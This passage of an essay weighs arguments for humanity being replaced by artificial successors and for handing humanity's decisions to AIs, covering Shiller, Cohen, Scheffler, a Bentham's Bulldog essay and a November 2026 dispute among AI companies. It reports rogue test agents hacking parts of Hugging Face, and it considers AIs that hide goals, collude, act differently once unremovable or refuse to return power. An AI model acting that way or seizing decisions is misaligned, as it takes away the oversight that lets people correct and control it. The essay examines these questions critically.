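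How much this uncertainty matters depends on whether humanity would survive without a successor. Suppose a successor would be worth 100 if it was conscious and nothing if it wasn't. To reach Christiano's level of 90, people would need to be 90 per cent sure that it was conscious, or 80 per cent sure if an unconscious successor would still be worth 50. Neither kind of test can justify that much confidence yet. A 10 per cent chance of consciousness falls far short of both thresholds. In Lavazza and Vilaça's emergency, however, humanity is about to die out anyway, so even that chance might be better than none, provided that the successors' lives would be worth living.

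## Whether better beings may replace humanity

Lavazza and Vilaça would turn to artificial successors only if humanity were about to die out anyway. Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that people should arrange their own extinction even if they could survive, so that artificial beings with better lives can use the Earth's resources. He assumes that these beings would be conscious, which sets aside the doubts about testing for consciousness. Better tests wouldn't settle the remaining moral question of whether we have any good reason to stay if a successor really would be happier and kinder than us.

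### Shiller's argument

The argument has five premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way they choose, including consciousness, love and the enjoyment of beauty.
2. They will be able to leave out much of what spoils human lives, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy, so the artificial beings will have much better lives than ours.
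3. We should give future generations much better lives whenever the cost to us is comparatively low, even if our choice changes who is born.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would produce more well-being if they went to artificial beings instead of humans.
5. Humanity can die out at a comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.

Shiller concludes that once people can make such beings, they should let humanity die out and give the resources to its replacements. People would do this by having fewer children, or none, rather than by murder, suicide or force. The last humans would have both each other and their artificial progeny for company. He leaves open whether anyone has a duty to take part, because a right to decide about reproduction may mean that a couple who have a baby do nothing wrong. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent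 thing" for our species to do.

The argument's main moral claim is its third premise, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He defends it by comparing it with the common belief that we shouldn't make ourselves a little better off by doing far greater harm to future generations. For example, it would be wrong to go on heating the climate for profit. Shiller asks why we should have strong reasons not to worsen the future but none to improve it. The usual answer, that harming people is worse than failing to help them, seldom applies here, because a large policy also affects which people are born and so rarely makes any particular future person better or worse off. The rule against worsening the future must therefore tell us not to choose a lower level of well-being over a higher one, and Shiller thinks such a rule must also tell us to choose the higher level. He adds that nearly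 every big decision does some good and some harm in the distant future, so we could hardly decide anything if only the harm counted.

Shiller overlooks a position in between. Someone might think that we owe future generations good enough lives, but not the best lives possible. She could condemn ruining the climate and approve of policies that lift people out of misery, without thinking that contented humans must be replaced by ecstatic machines. She would have to decide how good is good enough, but Shiller faces a similar difficulty in deciding which costs are comparatively low.

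In a footnote, Shiller also says it is about equally plausible that we should replace all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much. Readers who find this absurd may suspect that one of the premises is wrong, and he invites them to say which.

### The objections he answers

One objection is that imperfection makes our lives better, because achievements mean more when we might have failed. Shiller replies that people could give artificial beings obstacles too. They could design creatures that die, gamble, or look for love and mostly don't find it, if that made for better lives. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the amount of misery that makes our lives best. Nor do we create hardship for people just so they will enjoy overcoming it. Parents don't teach their children to manage money badly so that they will enjoy being solvent later,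 for example. This reply is convincing if people can design minds as freely as he assumes.

Another objection is that we could improve humans instead, by curing diseases and changing our genes. Shiller thinks it will probably be easier to build good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that nobody designed to be repaired. Even perfected humans would need food and a lot of space. There is little evidence for this prediction about effort and resources. He was right to expect faster progress in AI than in curing human vices, but that progress hasn't shown that machines can be happy. Machines also need large amounts of electricity, so we don't know that a happy machine would use fewer of the Earth's resources than a happy person.

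Lastly, humans might be worth keeping for the sake of variety, as pandas are. Shiller answers that artificial beings could be far more varied than people, but he allows that we might keep small communities of humans as well. This concedes more than he seems to notice. If keeping them would take almost no resources, his argument no longer shows that humanity should die out, only that it should become much smaller, with a result like Bernal's zoo of unaltered humans.

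### Counting well-being in three ways

Shiller doesn't say exactly why we should care about future generations. Some philosophers want as much well-being as possible, while others want whoever exists to be as well off as possible. The table below uses invented numbers to show the difference. A life's well-being is measured in points, and any life above zero is worth living. The 8 billion people alive at the time of the decision each lose five points if humanity is to end, mainly because they can't have children.

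| Invented future | People already alive | Later beings | Total (billions of points) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans continue | 8 billion at 60 | 10 billion humans at 60 | 1,080 | 60 |
| Many happy machines | 8 billion at 55 | 30 billion machines at 90 | 3,140 | 83 |
| Few happy machines | 8 billion at 55 | 5 billion machines at 90 | 890 | 68 |
| A vast number of mediocre machines | 8 billion at 55 | 100 billion machines at 30 | 3,440 | 32 |

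The total view holds that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, whoever has it. On this view, 30 billion happy machines would be better than humanity, and all of Shiller's premises hold. If the machines need so much energy that only 5 billion can exist, humanity is better, because the fourth premise, about making better use of resources, is then false. The 100 billion machines whose lives are only half as good as ours would also be better than humanity. Someone who holds the total view therefore doesn't need the premise that a successor's members would have better lives, because a large enough population could make up for worse ones. This is a mild case of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a big enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of excellent ones.

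An average view ranks outcomes by how well off their members are on average. On this view, replacing humanity with the happy machines would be better whether there are 5 billion or 30 billion of them, and replacing it with the mediocre ones would be worse. The fourth premise is irrelevant, because it doesn't matter how many beings the resources can support. The view also implies that one ecstatic machine on its own would be better than a planet full of happy people.

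On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. All three machine futures are worse for the 8 billion people already alive, who lose five points each. If humans continue, the machines never exist, so they are not made worse off. This view conflicts with the third premise because it implies that we have no reason to create happier beings in place of less happy ones. If the living lost nothing, it would give us no reason to oppose replacement or to favour it. The view also makes it hard to explain why ruining the climate is wrong if doing so changes who is born, which philosophers call the non-identity problem.

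An argument for replacing humanity can't rest on well-being alone. It also needs a view about whether we should create new happy beings or improve the lives of those who already exist, and intelligent people have disagreed about that for decades.

### What would be lost if nobody died early

Shiller's peaceful extinction would avoid most of what people fear about the end of humanity. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, which helps show what might still be bad about it. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short, but philosophers disagree about whether the absence of humans afterwards also matters.

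Equivalence views hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens. On these views, nothing would be wrong with extinction if everyone freely decided not to have children. Torres accepts a view of this kind, with some qualifications, and attributes another to the philosopher Jan Narveson, who argued that we have no duty to keep humanity going. Someone who holds an equivalence view has no objection to the outcome Shiller recommends, but also has no reason to bring it about. She would want to know how the last generation would feel. Torres points out that the last generation couldn't comfort each other, as people in trouble often do, by saying that it isn't the end of the world.

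Further-loss views hold that the absence of humans would be bad in itself, or because of what would disappear with us. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that one person's celibacy was not wrong, but that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime. Parfit compared peace, a war that killed 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that killed everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the less deadly war, because the survivors could rebuild and many generations might follow.

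Whether a successor could make up for the loss of humanity depends on why that loss would be bad. If it would be bad because it would prevent future happy lives, happy machines could make up for it. If it would be bad because the universe would lose its only moral agents, Shiller's artificial beings could make up for that too, since they could make moral choices. But if what matters is this species, or the things people have made and loved, even a much better successor might not make up for the loss.

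Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if there were no humans. Some want to end the damage we do to other species. Others, such as the philosopher David Benatar, think that everyone who comes into existence is harmed by it. Benatar would therefore reject the second half of Shiller's plan, the creation of billions of machines, because it would harm each of them. Shiller recommends human extinction for almost the opposite reason, since he wants the world to contain more good lives.

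In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) objects that Torres gives no clear reason for treating these as the three main positions. Shiller's position supports this objection, because he is a pro-extinctionist about our species but shares the concern with future value that leads many further-loss theorists to dread extinction. Torres partly allows for this by noting that some further-loss views count as pro-extinctionist if "humanity" means only *Homo sapiens*. The division is still useful for asking what people object to, though not every philosopher fits just one position.

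Vilaça also has a personal grievance, because Torres links Vilaça's work with Lavazza to "digital eugenics", a term Torres has used for the wish to do away with biology altogether. Vilaça answers that he and Lavazza never recommended replacing people who could survive. He is right about this. Wanting a successor in case humanity dies out is different from wanting humanity to die out.

He is less persuasive when he criticises Torres for concentrating on an imaginary superintelligence. He argues that people can only worry about so much, and that dramatic threats can distract them from threats supported by better evidence. That matters when a government decides which dangers to prepare for, but it has little bearing on whether replacement would be good, because we can learn what we value from cases that may never happen.

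### Cherishing what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping something valuable even when we could replace it with something more valuable. Cohen belonged to the political left, and he wasn't defending existing laws or privileges. He thought nearly everyone is conservative in this sense about some things.

In Cohen's example, a college teaches only undergraduates. Some new professors want to admit doctoral students, which would improve the undergraduates' education and so serve the founders' purpose. An older professor replies that teaching only undergraduates is part of what the college is. Its members can reasonably want to preserve that identity, and even outsiders have reason to preserve the college because it is a valuable creation. Cohen uses "personal value" for a thing's importance to people who have a special relationship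 with it. For example, a musician might keep the damaged instrument she learned on, even if nobody else would want it. He uses "particular value" for the value an intrinsically valuable thing has as the particular thing it is.

Cohen's main argument is that things with intrinsic value deserve to be cherished, and that someone who cares only about the amount of value in the world can't cherish them. You can sensibly say that you will value a painting until something better comes along, but it would be odd to say that you will cherish it until then. If you would happily exchange your Tintoretto for a slightly better Picasso, you treat the Tintoretto as a mere container for beauty. Someone who cares only about the amount of beauty can regret a loss of beauty, but has nothing to regret if an equal amount replaces it.

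This complaint against the total view is serious when applied to people. In the example with invented numbers, humans and machines matter only for the points they contribute, so replacing one with another is like moving water between jugs. But the complaint depends on the claim that everything intrinsically valuable deserves cherishing. We cherish our friends, and exchanging them for wittier ones would be horrible. A defender of the total view could reply that we feel this way because we love them, and that nobody needs to feel the same about a painting or a species she has no connection with.

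O'Brien (2022), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, thinks Cohen's examples don't show that his view is better than standard ones, and offers a different example that compares two histories. In one, a valuable thing that has always existed is destroyed today; in the other, the same thing comes into existence today and lasts forever. It exists for an equally endless time in both. Anyone who prefers the history without the destruction seems to care about more than how long the thing exists. The example isolates the question of whether anything besides duration matters, but it is so far from ordinary life that people may not have a firm opinion about it.

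Using Cohen's view against Shiller raises a further problem. In a peaceful extinction, everyone alive would live out their life, so no existing person would be destroyed or replaced. Only people not yet born would be missing, and it is up to us whether they will ever exist. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, raise a similar problem about changing future people's genes. They suggest that the bias can apply to future humans only if "humanity" is itself an existing thing. It plausibly is, since a college can last for centuries while its members die and others take their places. But then the argument is for preserving a continuing species or way of life, and we have to explain why that deserves cherishing as well as the people in it.

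Cohen also accepts that a big enough improvement can justify replacing something. If humanity is worth 100 and the bias adds 20, we should refuse a successor worth 110 but accept one worth 130, though with some regret about what we had lost. A successor as good as Shiller describes might easily pass this test. Cohen also held that justice always takes priority over the bias, as Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu point out. A successionist might reply that humanity is unjust and its replacement wouldn't be, but replacing the victims of injustice with happier beings doesn't do the victims justice.

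### Extra value or a different kind of value

If the bias means that existing things have extra value, it has an odd result. In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book in which Cohen's essay later appeared, Bader (2013) observes that a replacement will also exist once someone has made it. Suppose that people wrongly replace humanity, worth 120 with its bonus, with the successor worth 110. The successor then gets its own bonus, and if that bonus is also 20, the successor is worth 130. People should therefore oppose the replacement beforehand and be glad of it later. The argument from a successor's approval of itself has the same problem, but here even an impartial observer's verdict would change after the replacement.

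Bader thinks it would be better to say that some things have a status we must respect, and that this status is not an amount of value to add to a total. In the best-known version of this idea, Kant held that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while a person has a dignity above all price. If he is right, it is a mistake to ask whether one person is worth more than another, or whether two happy machines are worth more than one sad man.

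Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) defends human dignity within a Catholic tradition that gives it a religious basis. *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a declaration by the Vatican's doctrinal office, teaches that every human being has infinite dignity because God created and loves them. People don't earn this dignity by being clever, healthy or good, and they can't lose it. This conflicts with how Shiller compares lives. He lists our aching joints, foolish desires and early deaths as reasons for replacing us, but on the Catholic view a woman with dementia has the same dignity as a genius, and a being that never fell ill would not be worth more than she is.

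Dignity clearly rules out killing people to make room for better beings. It less clearly rules out a peaceful extinction, because a person who never exists has no dignity to violate. A Catholic can add that God wants humanity to continue and gave it a place in creation that people have no right to give away. Someone who doesn't believe in God needs another reason to oppose peaceful extinction. Kant's account of dignity doesn't provide one, since he thought all rational beings have dignity, whatever their species. If Shiller's machines could understand and follow moral principles, they would have dignity too. We would then have to treat both them and ourselves as irreplaceable, which would give us a strong reason not to destroy either group but wouldn't tell us which to create.

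### The human prejudice

Cohen suggests that humans are worth preserving partly because "they are us". He wouldn't want to use genetics to remove all our faults, even envy, because those faults are part of what makes us the creatures we cherish. This sounds like the attitude Page accused Musk of. People have defended prejudice against other races in much the same way.

The philosopher Bernard Williams defends loyalty to our species in his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He argues that we matter to ourselves, and that ours is the only point of view from which we can ask what matters. The universe has no point of view, so he thinks it is no insult to say that we don't matter to it. If someone tells us that there are human beings in a burning building, we try to rescue them without asking what is so good about humans. Williams thinks that their being human is reason enough, with no further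 explanation needed. Racists, by contrast, have usually felt a need to add something to "he is white", such as a false theory that everyone else is inferior.

Bernard Williams imagines aliens who are benevolent, fair and far-sighted. They study us carefully and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Some humans might agree and help them. Williams thinks it would be reasonable to ask these people whose side they are on. The aliens might be right by an impartial standard, but he doesn't think we have to judge our own destruction by one.

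An obvious objection is that a racist could ask the same question. A later paper, *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016), rejects the contrast Bernard Williams draws between racism and preferring humans. Racists happen to have given further reasons for their prejudice, but they could treat "he is white" as a basic reason that needs no support. And we haven't had to justify preferring humans simply because no other species has been able to ask us why being human matters, whereas the victims of racism can understand a racist's claims and argue back.

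They also vary the fire example by supposing that all the humans in the building are permanently unconscious. We would then feel less need to do everything possible to save them. This suggests that we normally care about human beings because they are persons, with capacities such as self-awareness and the ability to run their own lives. The example isn't decisive, because many people would still want to rescue an unconscious patient. But if we had to choose between that patient and a conscious alien, it would be hard to justify leaving the alien to burn just because it wasn't human.

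The best reply is to defend loyalty to humanity as we defend loyalty to a family or a country, with the same kinds of limits. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu borrow an account of partiality from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who thinks we can reasonably favour people with whom we share a history if that history has produced something good. A former SS soldier shares a history with his comrades but shouldn't be loyal to them, because what they did together was evil. A man has no special duty to an exact copy of his wife, because he hasn't spent his life with her. Most people from the same country don't know each other, but together they may have built something valuable, such as a health service.

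Humans share a history of this sort. Over thousands of generations we developed the abilities that make us persons, and we used them to produce science, art and a good deal of happiness. We have done terrible things too, but Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu believe the good outweighs the bad. They also think belonging to a shared human enterprise makes our lives better. Race gives no comparable reason for favouring some people over others.

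Preferring humans when deciding whom to create also differs from ordinary racism. A landlord who turns away a black family harms people who need a home. Deciding not to build a successor turns no one away, because the successor doesn't exist yet. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu make this point about "posthumans", and conclude that partiality can give us reason not to replace ourselves even if replacement would be better from an impartial point of view. A person who reasons this way can agree that machines would have full rights if they existed, and the charge of speciesism applies to her only if she mistreats them once they do.

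### How far loyalty goes

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu think partiality for humanity is weaker than the reasons we have to respect persons. If a human and a benevolent alien were both in a burning building and we could save only one, partiality could break the tie. If we had to choose between humanity and a more valuable alien civilisation, we may save humanity "at least up to a point". They don't say where that point is, so they have no definite answer to Shiller, who can always describe a slightly better successor.

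Loyalty to humanity isn't a reason to keep us exactly as we are, either. In the earlier paper, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu return to Cohen's example of All Souls College in Oxford. The college has installed electricity and plumbing without becoming something else, but a glass tower in its main quad would spoil it. Similarly, a longer lifespan might preserve much of what we value about being human, because we lose memory, hearing and strength as we age. They also describe a man whose envy is ruining his marriage and who takes a drug to control it. To save something more precious, he gives up one of the faults Cohen wanted us to keep.

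Partiality gives us a reason to resist sudden transformations, but it could be compatible with even great changes if they happened slowly. An old woman may have little in common with the child she used to be, but a continuous chain of memories and intentions connects them. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu think that a species could likewise change completely over a long period and still have a single history.

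Today's AIs have learned from human writing, but they took no part in the history that produced it. If humans and conscious machines spent five hundred years living together, building cities and arguing about politics, they would have the kind of shared history that Hurka describes. Our descendants might then have as much reason to be loyal to the machines as to other humans. The argument against replacement based on shared history could therefore weaken with time.

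### Attachment as a cost

It might be simpler to say that people love humanity and would suffer if it ended. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) explains the conservative bias by the attachment we form to things as we spend time with them, which makes losing them hurt. Someone who has gone to the same opera house for years will grieve when it closes, while an opera lover who has never been there may think the closure regrettable but not grieve. An existing thing therefore usually has an advantage over a better replacement that nobody knows yet.

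Quigley thinks we shouldn't try to get rid of such attachments, even though they make us turn down improvements, because a person who is always looking for something better can't be content. A man who keeps comparing his wife with possible replacements will have an unhappy marriage, even if he occasionally finds someone who scores higher. Quigley takes Cohen's idea of accepting some things as given to be the real justification for the bias. The bias has to be moderate, though, because someone who accepts everything as given will never leave a bad marriage or repeal an unjust law.

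Quigley models the bias as a number by which we multiply the value of familiar things. A moderate conservative might treat them as worth 1.2 times their real value, and an extreme one as worth three times. In the example with invented numbers, the 30 billion happy machines bring the total to about 2.9 times what it would be if humans continued. A multiplier of 1.2 would therefore be far too small to make human continuation the better outcome on the total view. A multiplier of three would be just enough, but he thinks a bias that strong is indefensible.

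Quigley's account helps explain why people alive now have reason to resist replacement. It gives little reason to preserve humanity in the long run, because attachments fade. He thinks this is a strength of his theory, since it explains why we want to restore a building that burned down last week more than one that burned down before we were born. But it also means that a generation brought up mostly by machines might have no attachment to the human species, and the reason to preserve it would then disappear. A company could bring this about on purpose.

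Shiller could accept all of this. Quigley says there is no final conflict between his conservatism and maximising value, because the pain of losing what we love also counts towards the total. Attachment is then part of the cost mentioned in the fifth premise, so whether humanity can die out at a comparatively low cost depends on how much people would mind and whether they would be right to mind.

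### The people who come after us

Samuel Scheffler's book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) gives a reason to think they would mind very much. By "the afterlife" he means other people's lives after our own deaths. In one thought experiment, you learn that you will live to a normal age, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. In another, which he takes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, humanity has become infertile, so everyone alive will live out their lives but nobody will be born. The infertile world is close to Shiller's proposal, except that nobody has chosen it and no machines take over.

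Scheffler thinks that many of us would lose interest in much of what we now do if we knew that nobody would come after us. A scientist who hopes for a cure for cancer in fifty years would have little reason to continue. People might also care less about writing novels, reforming governments or keeping up traditions, even if they had never thought of these activities as for future generations. He concludes that in some ways the survival of strangers who haven't been born yet matters more to us than our own, since most of us go on with our work knowing that we will die but might not be able to go on knowing that nobody would follow us.

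Scheffler is conjecturing about how people would react, and he might be wrong. The philosopher Susan Wolf, who comments on his argument in the same book, suggests that people facing the end would still have good reason to care for each other. Some pleasures would survive, such as a good dinner or a walk with a friend. If people recovered from the shock, as they often do from bereavement, the harm would be smaller than Scheffler expects.

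Suppose he is right and the well-being of the 8 billion living people drops from 60 points to 20 instead of to 55. With 30 billion happy machines, the total is then 2,860, still far above the 1,080 for a human future, so someone who holds the total view would still choose the machines. But Shiller's principle applies only if our sacrifice is comparatively small, and losing two thirds of everyone's well-being is hard to describe that way. Shiller could call it small compared with the gain to the machines, but then the word "comparatively" would protect hardly anyone, because enough happy machines would make any sacrifice look small.

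Shiller's better reply is that machines could be the people who come after us. Torres quotes a passage from a later book in which Scheffler lists what would disappear with humanity, including beautiful singing, intimate friendship and hilarious jokes. Artificial beings with minds like ours could have all of these. A composer might be happy to think of them performing her music in three hundred years, and a historian might hope that they would correct his mistakes. Machines would fill this role much better if they cared about the things we had begun, as they might if their values had grown out of ours. Even then, some people's work would lose its purpose, including the cancer researcher's, because the machines wouldn't need her cure.

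## Whether AIs should take over humanity's decisions

Even if humanity survived, people could lose much of their purpose if AIs made most of the important decisions. The dispute over such a handover is about who should decide, and whether deciding better gives someone the right to decide for others.

### Virtue, competence and speed

One detailed defence of handover is *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), an essay by a utilitarian who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. He argues that AIs should make most high-stakes decisions, and that these AIs should change their values when they meet a better moral argument rather than preserve whatever people value now. He points out that someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

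The first of his three reasons for handing decisions over to AIs is virtue. Evolution shaped humans without regard for morality, so our kindness has limits. People build AIs with moral aims in mind, and he thinks developers could make AIs almost as compassionate and honest as they liked. He already finds chatbots nicer and more reflective than people. If Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, were consistent enough to be president, he suspects he would prefer its decisions to those of most presidents.

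A chatbot's answers to questions about power are weak evidence of what it would do with power. In July 2026, hundreds of rogue OpenAI test agents hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform for developing AI models, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Other systems may behave better, but we couldn't tell which ones from pleasant conversation.

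His second reason is competence. A superintelligence might work out how to share the resources of space without wasting them on competition, or how to stop a small group from destroying a civilisation. The third is speed, because technology may advance so fast that humans could not respond to some threats in time.

He prefers AIs that reflect because he thinks nearly all the possible value of the future depends on getting difficult moral questions right. He thinks the AIs should follow moral truths if there are any, and otherwise act like a parliament of the theories people would hold after reflection. For example, if half of us would end up believing we should maximize total well-being, that theory would get half the seats. He guesses that such a compromise would be worth less than a tenth of the best possible world, and that a future without a handover to AIs would be worth less than a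 tenth of the compromise.

By these guesses, continued human rule is worth less than 1 on a scale where the best world is worth 100. A gamble with a 5 per cent chance of the best world and a 95 per cent chance of nothing would then be better than human rule. If human rule were worth 30, the same gamble would be terrible. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend such a gamble, and he can't measure which figure is closer. He argues that people rarely ask how to do the most good and tend to ignore moral advice they dislike. That is a reason to expect a flawed future, but it doesn't show that the future would be almost worthless.

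### Six conditions

Before any handover of most critical decisions, he would look for six things:

1. Strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly pursuing other goals.
2. A talent for philosophy and a real interest in moral truth, which professional philosophers could help to judge.
3. Willingness to go on changing their values instead of locking them in.
4. Stable preferences that change only for good reasons.
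5. Intelligence far beyond ours.
6. A good record on smaller decisions, such as running a company, followed by a period in which humans make the big decisions with AI advice.

He thinks current AIs fail the fourth condition, so he isn't proposing a handover now. The second condition may be the hardest to check. Philosophers can spot a bad argument, but if an AI reached a conclusion that nearly all of them rejected, they might not know whether it had discovered something or made a mistake. A good record of running a company would also be weaker evidence than it seems, because the owners can dismiss an AI that runs it badly, and the AI might behave differently once nobody could dismiss it.

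The conditions are also in tension with the argument from speed. If events move too fast for humans to make decisions, there may not be time for a long trial, and if there is time, there is less need to hurry. He could answer that AIs should gain power gradually as the evidence improves, but someone would still need time to examine the evidence.

Bentham's Bulldog also worries that a company or government might build an AI to serve its own interests and then hand power to it. He suggests requiring AIs from rival companies to agree on a plan, while investigators check for collusion. This would make it harder for one company to cheat, but it would do less to prevent honest mistakes, because AIs trained on much the same writing could easily make the same mistakes.

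### Humans keep the solar system

Someone who dislikes the idea of AIs deciding everything might accept a compromise proposed by Bentham's Bulldog, in which humans would control the solar system and a large share of resources, and AIs would direct the rest of the universe. He thinks most people would lose little they care about, because their concerns lie on or near Earth and distant resources would take a very long time to reach. The AIs might use those resources to create vast numbers of happy digital minds.

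For people alive today, this would hardly be a handover. Parliaments would still set taxes and declare wars, and all his criticisms of human judgement would still apply to them. He accepts that humans might make serious moral errors in their own region, but thinks the arrangement is worth that risk.

His other arguments make the bargain hard to keep. He warns that future technology could let a small group threaten civilisations spread across galaxies. If so, the AIs running those civilisations couldn't safely leave alone a solar system full of fallible humans. He also suggests that handover could happen peacefully if people gave digital minds the vote, since these minds would soon outnumber us. Humans would then lose control of the solar system unless they denied the digital minds there the political rights he wants them to have.

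Humans would hold one star and the AIs billions, so the agreement would last only as long as the AIs respected it. Trustworthy AIs might always keep their word, but Bentham's Bulldog wants them to act on better moral arguments when they find them. They might one day decide that happier beings could make better use of the Earth.

### Locked in or adrift

The essay's central argument is a dilemma for people who fear that AIs would take the future somewhere alien. Over very long periods, values either stay roughly the same or change a great deal. To keep them the same, some generation would have to prevent later ones from revising them, and we would be horrified if the ancient Egyptians had done this to us. But if values do change a great deal, the distant future will seem alien to us whoever is in charge, so its strangeness is no special objection to rule by AIs.

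He sees four possible futures. Humans might stay in charge forever, though he doubts they could compete with much cleverer AIs for that long. AIs might enforce something close to our present values. AIs might hold power without anyone guiding their values, in which case the values that spread most efficiently would become dominant. Or reflective AIs might decide. He prefers this last future because it is the only one in which he expects values to change for good reasons.

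Values either change or stay the same, but not all change is drift. People can also change their values for good reasons, as many did over slavery. This can happen gradually, with each generation keeping only the values it can defend. The result after thirty generations might astonish us, even though people at each stage could have explained what they were doing. Bentham's Bulldog relies on the same distinction, since he doesn't call it drift when reflective AIs change their minds.

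Gradual revision by humans is therefore a third option between lock-in and drift. It may still lead to an unfamiliar future, so he is right that avoiding strangeness is, on its own, a poor reason to prefer human rule. The better reason is that people would take part in changing the values they live by.

A society can also lock in very little. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, but lets later generations change most other things. Bentham's Bulldog considers locking in only the most important values, and says this amounts to his solar-system compromise. But people can protect elections and free speech without fixing the conclusions voters reach. If the Egyptians had left us only a rule against taking away the next generation's power to change the rules, we would have little to complain about, and that rule would also forbid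 permanently handing humanity's decisions to AIs.

He objects to proposals for continued human control on practical grounds. Human judgement has improved over time, but it may not improve enough before somebody settles the future for good. If AIs told people that the suffering of wild animals was a catastrophe, he expects that most would ignore them. He compares a human veto over wiser AIs to a beginner's veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. He has a point about motivation, since plenty of people who think eating meat is wrong still eat it. The chess comparison is weaker because Carlsen and the beginner agree about what counts as winning, while people who argue about wild animals disagree partly about what we should be trying to achieve.

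He would like an early handover to be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention, so that humans could go on revising their values, provided that the AIs obeyed the convention. He asks why giving AIs power that might return to humans should be riskier than leaving humans with power that might pass to AIs. Christiano's reason for waiting is one answer, because people who keep power can still hand it over next year. If superintelligent AIs refused to give it back, probably nobody could make them. Humans have also kept harmful institutions going for centuries, as Bentham's Bulldog says, but the people who opposed those institutions faced other humans, whom they had some chance of defeating.

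### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026 the idea of handover became a public dispute among AI companies. Mills (2026) reported on the beliefs of some Anthropic employees in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for the news site Axios. Unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions told her there was a consensus among these employees that humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, instead of fighting to keep control. She also mentioned a company slide from several years earlier, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

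An Anthropic spokesperson answered that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had often publicly supported human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In Mills's account, the spokesperson didn't deny that some employees hold the view.

Mills also listed earlier remarks by Amodei. In February, Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans, perhaps using principles derived from human values. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

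Amodei replied the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit reproduces. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that turning over government to AI was a terrible idea. His view on letting AI do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, is mixed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) says that he did not address his previous remarks. That is slightly unfair, because he did defend his statement that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons, though he didn't explain his remark about life-critical cases.

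Executives at other companies had already spoken against handover, without naming Anthropic. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said earlier in November that he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Amodei accused some of his fellow chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling products that automate as much as his do. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei.

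All these companies had money at stake. Anthropic had gone public the week before, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, and its competitors could benefit if the public saw it as the company that wanted machines to rule. None of the executives defended handover, so they were partly arguing about who secretly supported it.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the view that AIs will take over humanity's decisions is extremely common in AI safety circles, but that only some of those who hold it think this would be good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a man who builds AI at one of the large companies and seems to expect a handover without wanting one. He said that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived.

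### If the AI really did decide better

If people had proof that an AI would govern better than any human government, with fewer wars and fewer hungry children, many reasons for keeping humans in charge would disappear. We often object to autocrats because they hear only good news, favour their friends and cling to power after they fail. These faults lead to bad decisions, so they would give us no reason to reject an AI we knew would make good ones.

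Amodei argues that we should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, even if autocracy made better or faster decisions than democracy. Supporters of autocracy, he writes, have claimed since ancient times that it does, though he doubts this. He thinks the argument applies "word for word" to government by AI, so evidence that AI makes better decisions can't refute it.

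One could still deny that self-determination matters so much. Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that democracy is valuable only for its results. We elect representatives instead of voting on everything, we don't let children vote, and we don't ask the ignorant how to develop cancer treatments. But voters can dismiss their representatives, and children get the vote when they grow up. An oncologist may know far more than her patient, which gives him a reason to listen to her, but he has no duty to obey and can refuse the treatment. The comparison with government is weaker, though, because a patient's decision mainly affects himself, while a government's decisions affect everyone.

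In a February interview quoted by Obsolete, Amodei suggested that representative governments might have a say in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out its values, but said he wouldn't do this today because legislation is so slow. Temporarily putting off democratic control isn't the same as rule by AI, but it trades some legitimacy for efficiency.

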